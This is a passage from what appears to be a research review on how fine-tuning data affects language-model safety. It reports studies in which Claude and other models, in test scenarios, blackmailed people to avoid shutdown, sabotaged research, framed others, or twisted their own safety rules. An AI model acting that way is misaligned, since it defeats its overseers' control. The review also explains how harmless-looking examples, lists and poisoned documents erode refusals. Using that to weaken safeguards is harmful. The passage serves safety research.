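| Weighted influence, near-duplicates excluded | 1.215 | 1.261 | 1.169 | 1.308 |

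Examples that help in a prompt seem to help in training too, since every influence score is above 1. But selecting by difficulty did about as well as the full method, and better than selecting by influence with near-duplicates allowed. The full method's small advantage in three of the four tests may therefore come from its rule against near-duplicates. DEITA, which relies most on a model's judgement of quality, had the lowest score each time, even though it also selects for diversity.

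This is indirect evidence for a link between the two kinds of influence. Han and Huang compared whole subsets and did not measure what each example contributed to training. Their main comparison also did not include a randomly chosen tenth of the data, so some of the advantage over the full collection could come from training on less data. In a separate medical test, the chosen examples did clearly better than random ones. On one set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.6% with the chosen examples, 32.3% with random ones and 40.5% with the full data.

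The result also depends on the test. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a word limit, training on the full collection beat training on the chosen tenth in all four settings. With Llama-3.1-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, the scores were 48.8 for the full collection and 42.4 for the tenth. This is probably because a model has to see many kinds of instruction to learn to obey them.

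### When hard examples help

The evidence for choosing hard examples comes mostly from mathematics. Ye and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 easy, 500 harder and 500 very hard problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The copy trained on the hardest set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 percentage points higher than the copy trained on the easiest. The hardest problems came from earlier AIME competitions, which gave that copy an advantage, but it also did best on a test of other competition problems. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, so it had more text to learn from.

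Ye and colleagues' result and Han and Huang's conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measure difficulty differently. Ye and colleagues chose problems that models often got wrong and paired them with careful solutions. A high IFD score can also indicate a response that doesn't fit its prompt, which teaches a model nothing useful. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that researchers still have no precise notion of difficulty.

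The model's starting ability probably matters more than the difficulty of the problems. After training on the same 817 problems, Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, while Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, scored 10.0%. The older model presumably also started lower, so the gap is not entirely due to a difference in learning. Still, a solution to a hard problem probably helps most when a model already knows the individual steps and has to learn how to combine them.

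The number of training examples matters too. When Han and Huang raised the share of selected data from 5% to 20%, performance peaked at 15% and then fell slightly. In Nayak and colleagues' tests, random selection compared better with other methods as the number of examples grew. A set of only a few hundred examples has little room for things the model can already do, while a broad sample of tens of thousands will include plenty of hard examples anyway. None of these studies compares hard and easy examples across several set sizes, and their models have at most 32 billion weights, so it is unclear which mix would work best at each set size for the strongest models of 2026.

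## Which training examples make a model less safe?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, on subjects such as malware and fraud, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. After one pass through Dolly, a similar collection, the share was 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama 2.

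Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies, possibly because they made larger and less stable changes to the weights. More passes through the data did not always lead to more harmful replies.

Screening such data for harmful text isn't enough, because it contains hardly any. Another approach is to score each example by how much it would weaken the model's refusals, and remove the highest-scoring ones before training. This only works if some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others.

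### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that training examples with no openly harmful content can make a model less safe. They removed anything openly harmful from the Alpaca dataset, then searched the rest for the 100 examples most likely to weaken the refusals of Llama 2 7B. The model answered none of 520 harmful requests before this training, and 71.0% of them after training on the selected examples alone. It answered 13.0% after training on 100 random examples instead, and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones.

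The 71.0% came from a search that compared the model's activations on each example with its activations on harmful answers. A search based on gradients reached 66.5% and was more reliable on other datasets. It gives each example $z$ the score

$$\text{risk}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{harm} - g(z) \cdot g_{safe}$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient, scaled to length 1, of the loss on the first ten tokens of the example's answer. The reference gradient $g_{harm}$ is the average gradient over ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{safe}$ is the average over the same requests with refusals. Both terms of the score are gradient similarities, so a high score means a training step on $z$ should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals.

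Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.35 to the refusals, and another has similarities of 0.10 and −0.05. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives a score of −0.05 for the first example and 0.15 for the second. The first example scores lower, even though it is closer to the harmful answers, because training on it would favour refusals even more.

When He and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to a higher attack success rate (53.1%) than the 100 highest-ranked (46.6%). When they also subtracted similarity to refusals, the rate for the 100 lowest-ranked was 3.8%. A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share much of their language and subject, and the subtraction probably cancels much of this similarity.

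Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. In one ranking, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list. In another, which used hate speech as the harmful reference, 32 were mathematics problems or unit conversions. He et al. then trained the model on lists and mathematics problems picked from Alpaca without using the scores.

| 100 examples from Alpaca | Attack success rate (%) |
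| --- | --- |
| Random | 13.0 |
| Random lists | 39.4 |
| Random mathematics | 56.3 |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5 |

The list format itself seems to cause some of the increase, because the rate also rose, to 55.5%, when the researchers rewrote the random examples' answers as lists. One conjecture is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model just trained to begin answers with "1." may be less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

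Training a model to improve its mathematics can also make it less safe. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, training on 100 random examples raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0% but also raised the attack success rate from 0% to 41.0%. Training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples instead raised accuracy to 19.2% and the attack success rate to 19.4%. The filter therefore roughly halved the increase in the attack success rate. It may also have reduced the gain in accuracy, although a difference of 1.8 points on 500 questions could easily be chance.

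### How much depends on the training settings

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that almost any fine-tuning can break a model's refusals, and that examples that conflict with safety only make the damage more severe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, and two versions of it with extra safety training, on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety according to two ranking methods. The attack success rate was above 52% every time.

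Guo and colleagues base one of their two methods on He and colleagues' method, but they describe it as comparing examples only with harmful answers. That version had already failed on Llama 2. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Attack success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 76.2 |
| 100 lowest-ranked, using harmful answers only | 53.1 | 52.7 |
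| 100 lowest-ranked, using harmful answers and refusals | 3.8 | not tested |

The 2026 result shows that random examples can be enough to break a model's refusals, but it doesn't show that the better filter fails. Under the other ranking method, the lowest-ranked examples led to rates of 62% to 71%. In the version of the model with the most safety training, they did slightly more harm than random examples.

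The difference for random examples, 13.0% against 76.2%, is harder to explain. Both studies used the same learning rate and batch size and made five passes through the data, but with different models, test requests and judges. The newer model probably explains only part of the gap, because He and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on 100 random examples and found a rate of 25.9%.

The method of training matters at least as much as the choice of examples. Guo and colleagues repeated their test with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, a correction of rank 32 has only 64,000 adjustable numbers. After training on 100 random examples with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 2.4%, compared with 75.4% in the matching run that trained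 all the weights. But LoRA mostly delays the damage, since the rate reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

Training all the weights on 100 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A loss that large suggests the training settings were too aggressive for this model. But Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so refusals can fail without a comparable loss of knowledge.

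Guo and colleagues think that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the signal for refusing survived fine-tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Ten examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful. Their activation-copying experiment is weaker evidence. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would have worked wherever the damage was.

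### A filter based on compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *DataShield*. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B still separated harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but it had become more compliant in general. Their filter, DataShield, is therefore designed to identify examples that would make the model more compliant.

They begin with 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The average activations for the harmful answers minus the average for the refusals give a direction $v$ that represents compliance. An automatic test picks the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of answer best. Each training example then gets the score

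$$\text{score} = (h_{target} - h_{model}) \cdot v$$

where $h_{target}$ is the average activation for the answer in the training data and $h_{model}$ is the average for the answer the model would have given by itself. If the model already answers in the same way, the score is near zero, since there is little left to learn. Generating an answer for every example would be slow, so in practice the researchers estimate $h_{model}$ from the last token of the prompt.

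To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained models with LoRA on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. For Llama 3 8B trained on Dolly examples, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 91.0% with the highest-scoring examples, 37.0% with random ones and 2.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. The original model's rate was 12.8%, so training on the lowest-scoring examples made it safer.

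A filter based only on the content of the text did much worse. The examples that Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe text, rated riskiest led to a rate of 82.5%. But the examples it rated safest led to 66.8%, far more than random ones, so filtering by its ratings would have kept data that was more damaging than average.

Developers usually want to keep most of their data, so removing only the riskiest fifth is a more realistic test. The table shows attack success rates after training on all 10,000 examples and after training on the 8,000 left after filtering.

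| Model and data | Before training (%) | No filter (%) | Gradient filter of He and colleagues (%) | DataShield (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 26.8 |
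| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 |

DataShield helped in every case, but the models trained on Dolly still answered about half of the harmful requests. The remaining 80% of the data evidently contains many examples that weaken refusals, which fits the finding that random examples can be enough to weaken them. Zhang and colleagues measured only safety here, so the table doesn't show how well the filtered models learned their new tasks.

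In Dolly, the riskiest examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers. The safest were mostly classification, extracting facts from a text, and questions about a passage in the prompt. One of the risky examples advises a child on how to fake an illness to miss school, although the collection has a reputation for being harmless.

### Filtering nearly a million examples

Comparing gradients used to be too slow for the largest fine-tuning collections. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made it fast enough for Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples. They computed gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a small model with 600 million weights, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

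SafeTulu is a training collection from which the 20% of examples most similar to a set of 43,469 unsafe answers were removed. Three small models were trained on it and then attacked with GCG, which adds a string of optimised characters to a harmful request. The table compares SafeTulu with the full collection and with a version filtered by another language model that judged the text for safety.

| Model | Full data (attack success rate, %) | Filtered by a language model (%) | SafeTulu (%) |
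| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The filtered models' abilities in mathematics, coding and medicine stayed about the same. Reddy and colleagues describe the reduction as up to 22%, but that figure is relative. The largest absolute drop is about 11 percentage points, and the models remained easy to attack.

SafeTulu also did better than data filtered with the method of He and colleagues. This is surprising because the newer score compares examples only with unsafe answers, leaving out the refusals that had seemed essential. The newer score also uses the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens, and groups the unsafe answers into clusters instead of averaging them all. Nobody has tested which of these changes made up for the missing refusals.

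The filter removed 19.4% of one set of school-level mathematics problems and 7.9% of a harder set, while the language model removed almost the same share of both. The filter was also more likely to remove word problems, simple requests to write a Python function, and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply at once. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not test whether retraining a model without each kind of example made it safer.

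The three studies agree only loosely on what makes a harmless example risky. Lists stand out among the risky examples in Alpaca, and long, open-ended answers stand out in Dolly. In Tulu 3, the removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in about half of the major subsets. A simple rule such as "delete all lists" would therefore be a poor substitute for scoring the examples with the model to be trained.

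### Emergent misalignment through fine-tuning

Openly bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, whether in training or in a prompt. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code advocated enslaving humans. Later studies found the same effect with subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

The loss of safety comes from bad examples, not from fine-tuning in general. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on bad advice about medicine, law or security. On eight unrelated questions, 17% to 35% of the replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice about the same subjects.

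A set of bad medical answers fits the rule "give bad medical advice", but it also fits "give bad advice" or "be a harmful assistant". One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model has already learned many harmful characters from its pretraining. Strengthening one of them may reduce the loss more easily than learning a habit that applies only to medicine.

### Which bad examples matter most

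Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied whether all bad examples contribute equally to this effect. They used three sets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples in each. In most tests, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B with LoRA. After training, they asked the model each of 44 questions ten times, and another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each reply for alignment from 0 to 9. They counted replies that scored below 3 as misaligned.

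To score the training examples, they used influence functions with EK-FAC. The behaviour of interest has to be a single number, so they combined the model's own replies into one. In simplified form, it is

$$f(w) = \sum_q \sum_j (m_{qj} - \bar{m}_q) \log p_w(r_{qj} \mid q)$$

where $r_{qj}$ is the $j$-th reply to question $q$, $m_{qj}$ is how misaligned it was, and $\bar{m}_q$ is the average for that question. Replies that are worse than average count positively and better ones negatively. Anything that all the replies share, such as being in English, roughly cancels out, just as it does when a filter subtracts the similarity to refusals.

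They then checked the scores by removing examples and retraining the model 12 times on each version of the data. The results for career advice were roughly as follows.

| Training data | Misaligned replies (%) |
| --- | --- |
| All the bad advice | 45 |
| Without a random fifth | 45 |
| Without the most influential fifth | 40 |
| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55 |

The last two rows differ by nearly 15 points, which shows that the examples are not interchangeable. Still, removing the most influential fifth of them lowered the rate by only 5 points, in line with the weak effects of deletion in other studies.

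The choice of examples mattered far more when the model trained on only a few. After training on one selection of 5% of the data, about 300 examples, the model gave up to 60% misaligned replies, compared with 20% for another selection of the same size. A random 5% did slightly more damage than the full set. Even the least influential examples therefore did considerable harm, and a screener who caught 95% of the bad advice might not have made the model any safer.

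The influence scores predicted misalignment across the whole ranking, not just at its ends. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top-scoring group and about 20 points lower for the bottom-scoring group. Between these two groups, the rate mostly rose with the score.

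How the influential examples differed from the rest is much less clear. A language model rated each piece of advice for how wrong it was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the problem was and how confident the answer sounded. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence scores. An example's length and the model's loss on it were also poor predictors of influence.

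Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach the narrow task. A model trained on the full data gave bad career advice about 95% of the time. A model trained on only the least influential fifth did so slightly below 80% of the time. Paulo and colleagues say they have found no convincing explanation for the rest of the difference.

WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, detected some of the same differences. But removing the fifth of the career advice that it rated most harmful hardly changed the misalignment rate. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, much better than the influence scores. Filtering by influence still changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's ratings, so how harmful an example looks is evidently not the same as how much it changes the model.

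The models also disagreed about which examples mattered. Scoring the examples twice with the same model but different random seeds gave a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using Olmo's own. Still, SafeTulu shows that even scores from a very small model can help several others.

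### Searching for a trait inside the model

Influence functions can be misled by the wording of a test reply. Suppose that a model answers a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentions privacy and free speech. The top training examples might then be about law. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found this kind of mistake and proposed a way around it. They keep the influence function but change the behaviour $f$ from the probability of a reply to

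$$f_v(w) = v \cdot a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a test input and $v$ is a direction that represents a trait, such as being evil. The score then estimates how much a training example would strengthen the trait, whatever words the reply contains. In the revenge example, the new scores pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The method is as slow as ordinary influence functions, so the researchers derived faster approximations. Leaving out the curvature and some other terms gives a score with the same form as DataShield's, except that the direction represents evil instead of compliance. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full method. The simplest version multiplies the activations of each training example by $v$, and took 57 seconds.

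Kowal and colleagues tested all of these by filtering the data and training again. Their four datasets covered opinions, medical advice, computer code and mathematics solutions, and each was half good and half bad. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Concept Influence changed the models' behaviour more predictably than ordinary influence functions did. The fast versions did well on medical advice and opinions. They were less reliable on mathematics, where the errors look nothing like evil replies, and the simplest version sometimes failed completely.

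The insecure code shows how an average can hide a risk. Training on the full mixed set gave the model an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on a small, high-scoring part of it gave a score about ten times higher.

The researchers also filtered OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simplest filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging, although the evil score was already so low without filtering that there was little to improve.

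### Where the harmful characters come from

Vetter and colleagues looked for the traits themselves with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many thousands of features. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice, and listed the features that had become stronger. Many of the relevant ones involved jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. Features for refusing and showing empathy had become weaker.

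The researchers tested whether these features cause misalignment by strengthening them one at a time in models trained only on good advice. About a fifth of the 126 features they selected led to coherent, misaligned replies. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature for a harmful persona made 62% of the replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same list had almost no effect. Weakening harmful features in misaligned models, or strengthening the safe ones, often reduced misalignment to a few percent.

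Vetter and colleagues then looked for texts that might have taught the models these characters. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they searched a million web pages from an open collection for text that activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning on these pages, however, did not reliably cause misalignment. When the researchers cleaned up the pages and added a suitable question to each, at most 4.6% of the replies were misaligned, and in that case nearly a third of the replies were incoherent. When they fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% and the replies stayed mostly coherent. Questions and answers based on random pages led to much lower rates in the same models, so the subject of the examples matters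 as well as their form.

A dark subject alone is a poor sign that a training example is dangerous. A filter that removed every story with a villain would delete a lot of fiction, while text that reads like an assistant's replies may be a greater risk. The effective examples had both that format and a model-written style, so the study can't separate their effects.

### How many bad examples it takes

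These studies all concern data that people collected without meaning to harm a model, or that researchers made for a test. An attacker can also add bad documents to a training set, which is called poisoning. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow.

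This result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training set. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 poisoned documents are enough. In a training set of one million documents, they make up 0.02%, and someone who checks 10,000 documents at random would find about two. In a set of 100 million, they make up 0.0002%, and the same person would almost certainly find none, even though the documents are just as dangerous.

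Adding clean data does not reliably counteract poisoned data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that in small models it can make the poisoned data more effective. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that examples can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as its data.

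## Which examples should developers choose to align a model?

Developers can filter out some of the examples that make a model less safe, but they also have to decide which examples to add. The obvious choice is to show the model behaving well in the kind of situation where it has behaved badly. Anthropic tried this after tests in 2025 revealed agentic misalignment in its Claude 4 models. When these models had a goal and tools such as email, they sometimes did seriously unethical things to reach the goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model reads in a company's emails that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him.

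*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports which training examples reduced a model's misbehaviour in three kinds of fictional scenario, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed good behaviour in a situation much like the test.

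They then added an instruction to the prompt used to generate the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted it before training. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but it was more likely to explain why. Training on responses produced with the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

Two of the transcripts show the difference. In the one generated without an instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats dwells on how dangerous a rival system is, then declines to sabotage it. In the other, the assistant explains that altering performance data would falsify records, and decides to state its objections openly and use the proper channels.

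The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, because results were similar when the researchers cut the sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts. A more likely explanation is that a bare refusal is ambiguous. Declining to sabotage a rival fits the rule "act honestly", but it also fits "don't sabotage boat-repair systems" and "deal with the urgent task first". A stated reason rules out some of these interpretations. However, the instruction may also have changed what the assistant did instead of misbehaving, such as raising an objection, so the reasons may not explain the whole gap.

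### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on about 85 million tokens of these transcripts reduced the rate to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got an equally good result with only 3 million tokens of what they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and suggests requiring human approval only for actions that could seriously disrupt service.

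The conversations look much less like the test than the earlier transcripts do, because the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. The model trained on them also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios.

The researchers made the set in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
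2. For each section, generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the draft, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the response to follow the constitution more closely.

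Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The subject of the conversations was the same in both cases, so ethical dilemmas alone aren't enough to make good training data. But Kutasov and colleagues don't isolate what the rewriting improved, which could be the reasoning, the advice or the general quality of the text. It is also unclear why this set needed a rewrite when an added instruction was enough for the near-test scenarios.

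A team at Google DeepMind used a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash and also judged the rewriting stage to be the most important, although it did not run a full set of ablations. The team fine-tuned the model on single-turn advice. The model improved on all four safety tests, including multi-turn conversations with a deluded user and tasks with tools, though some improvements were mild.

A control experiment suggests that the values in such data matter, not just its careful style. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write two sets of about 18,000 advice conversations and stories, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contains no ethical guidance. They then trained a small add-on for a model, similar to a LoRA correction, on each set. With Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution add-on reduced several kinds of misaligned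 behaviour and almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information to get its way. Subtracting the handbook add-on, which cancels what the two sets have in common, reduced misaligned behaviour further in the broader tests, but it also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. The largest model they tested has 8 billion weights.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

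Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary documents before teaching them to chat. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, in forms such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. A large set with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than Sonnet 4's because it comes from a different model and only one of the three kinds of scenario.)

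The stories were meant to correct what a model has learned from science fiction. If its safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model may continue the text as a drama about a rogue AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's reasons and feelings. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

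Models trained on documents also recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on chats, which the researchers made by turning each document into a question and an answer. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about the model's values. Vetter and colleagues found that questions and answers spread a harmful persona better than web pages did, so documents may be better for teaching knowledge and chats for teaching behaviour.

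Even details that the task doesn't need can help. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training used plain chats, so a model could have learned that its safety rules apply only when it has no tools. Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to some reinforcement learning tasks, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for these tasks, but misalignment on the test scenarios fell slightly but significantly faster during training. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the tools may not account for all of the gain.

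### How training near a test can hide a failure

A test covers only a few of the situations a model will encounter, and its score is useful if those few are typical of the rest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations, both in a blackmail test and elsewhere. If its developers train it on blackmail scenarios until it never misbehaves in the test, it could still misbehave in 20% of other tempting situations, and the test would no longer show this.

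Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained only two released Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the near-test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. The models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related danger, in which common remedies for emergent misalignment only confine it to certain contexts.

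The same caution applies to Anthropic's best results. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Anthropic also wrote the training data, chose the tests and ran them on its own models, mostly mid-sized and small ones. It has used the methods in every model since Opus 4.5, along with many other improvements, so we can't tell from those models' progress how much any one kind of example contributed.

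### Demonstrations and the principle behind them

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case against relying on demonstrations of good behaviour. It argues that good behaviour in a limited set of situations rarely shows which principle lies behind it.

They illustrate this with cheese. Suppose an assistant says in training examples that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The preference could come from valuing cheap, widely available things, from valuing American things, or just from a taste in cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave the first explanation and another copy on documents that gave the second. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in subjects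 such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

In Bayesian terms, the cheese examples are about equally probable under both values, so they barely shift the log-odds between the two. The documents can shift the log-odds by changing the prior.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification that explains, for example, why a model should accept being replaced. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this specification, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations that followed it. The table shows how often the models misbehaved when acting as company email agents.

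| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither stage | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

Models trained on the documents first also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. But Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning. Although the documents looked nothing like the test, their subject was close to it, since the test is designed to provoke motives that include self-preservation.

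The researchers also compared a specification that contained only rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. This fell to 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations, so explanations seem to help a model interpret its rules.

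*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. The agentic result replicated. With the document stage, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved about 6% of the time, compared with 44% after the conversations alone. The cheese result was much less reliable. If documents determine what a model learns from the cheese examples, they should have a larger effect when cheese training follows than when it doesn't. Baines and colleagues tested this for two values in six models. The effect was clearly larger in six of the twelve cases, marginally larger in one, and not significantly different in five. They ran each case only once, but the original result may have depended on a favourable choice of model.

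### Conflicting examples and untaught rules

Baines and colleagues also designed a harder test, set in an invented world, in which the model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew. When they later tested it on assignments where the two choices differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

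They next replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 98% of the assignments fit both principles, so only these 164 distinguished between them, and they affected the model's choices more than all the documents did. In ordinary chats the model could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

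Midtraining on documents offers some protection in more realistic tests. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it.

Another experiment measured whether a model follows rules that it has only read about. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the charter documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them. Both models learned the other five rules fully from fine-tuning, with or without the charter documents.

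### OpenAI's negative result

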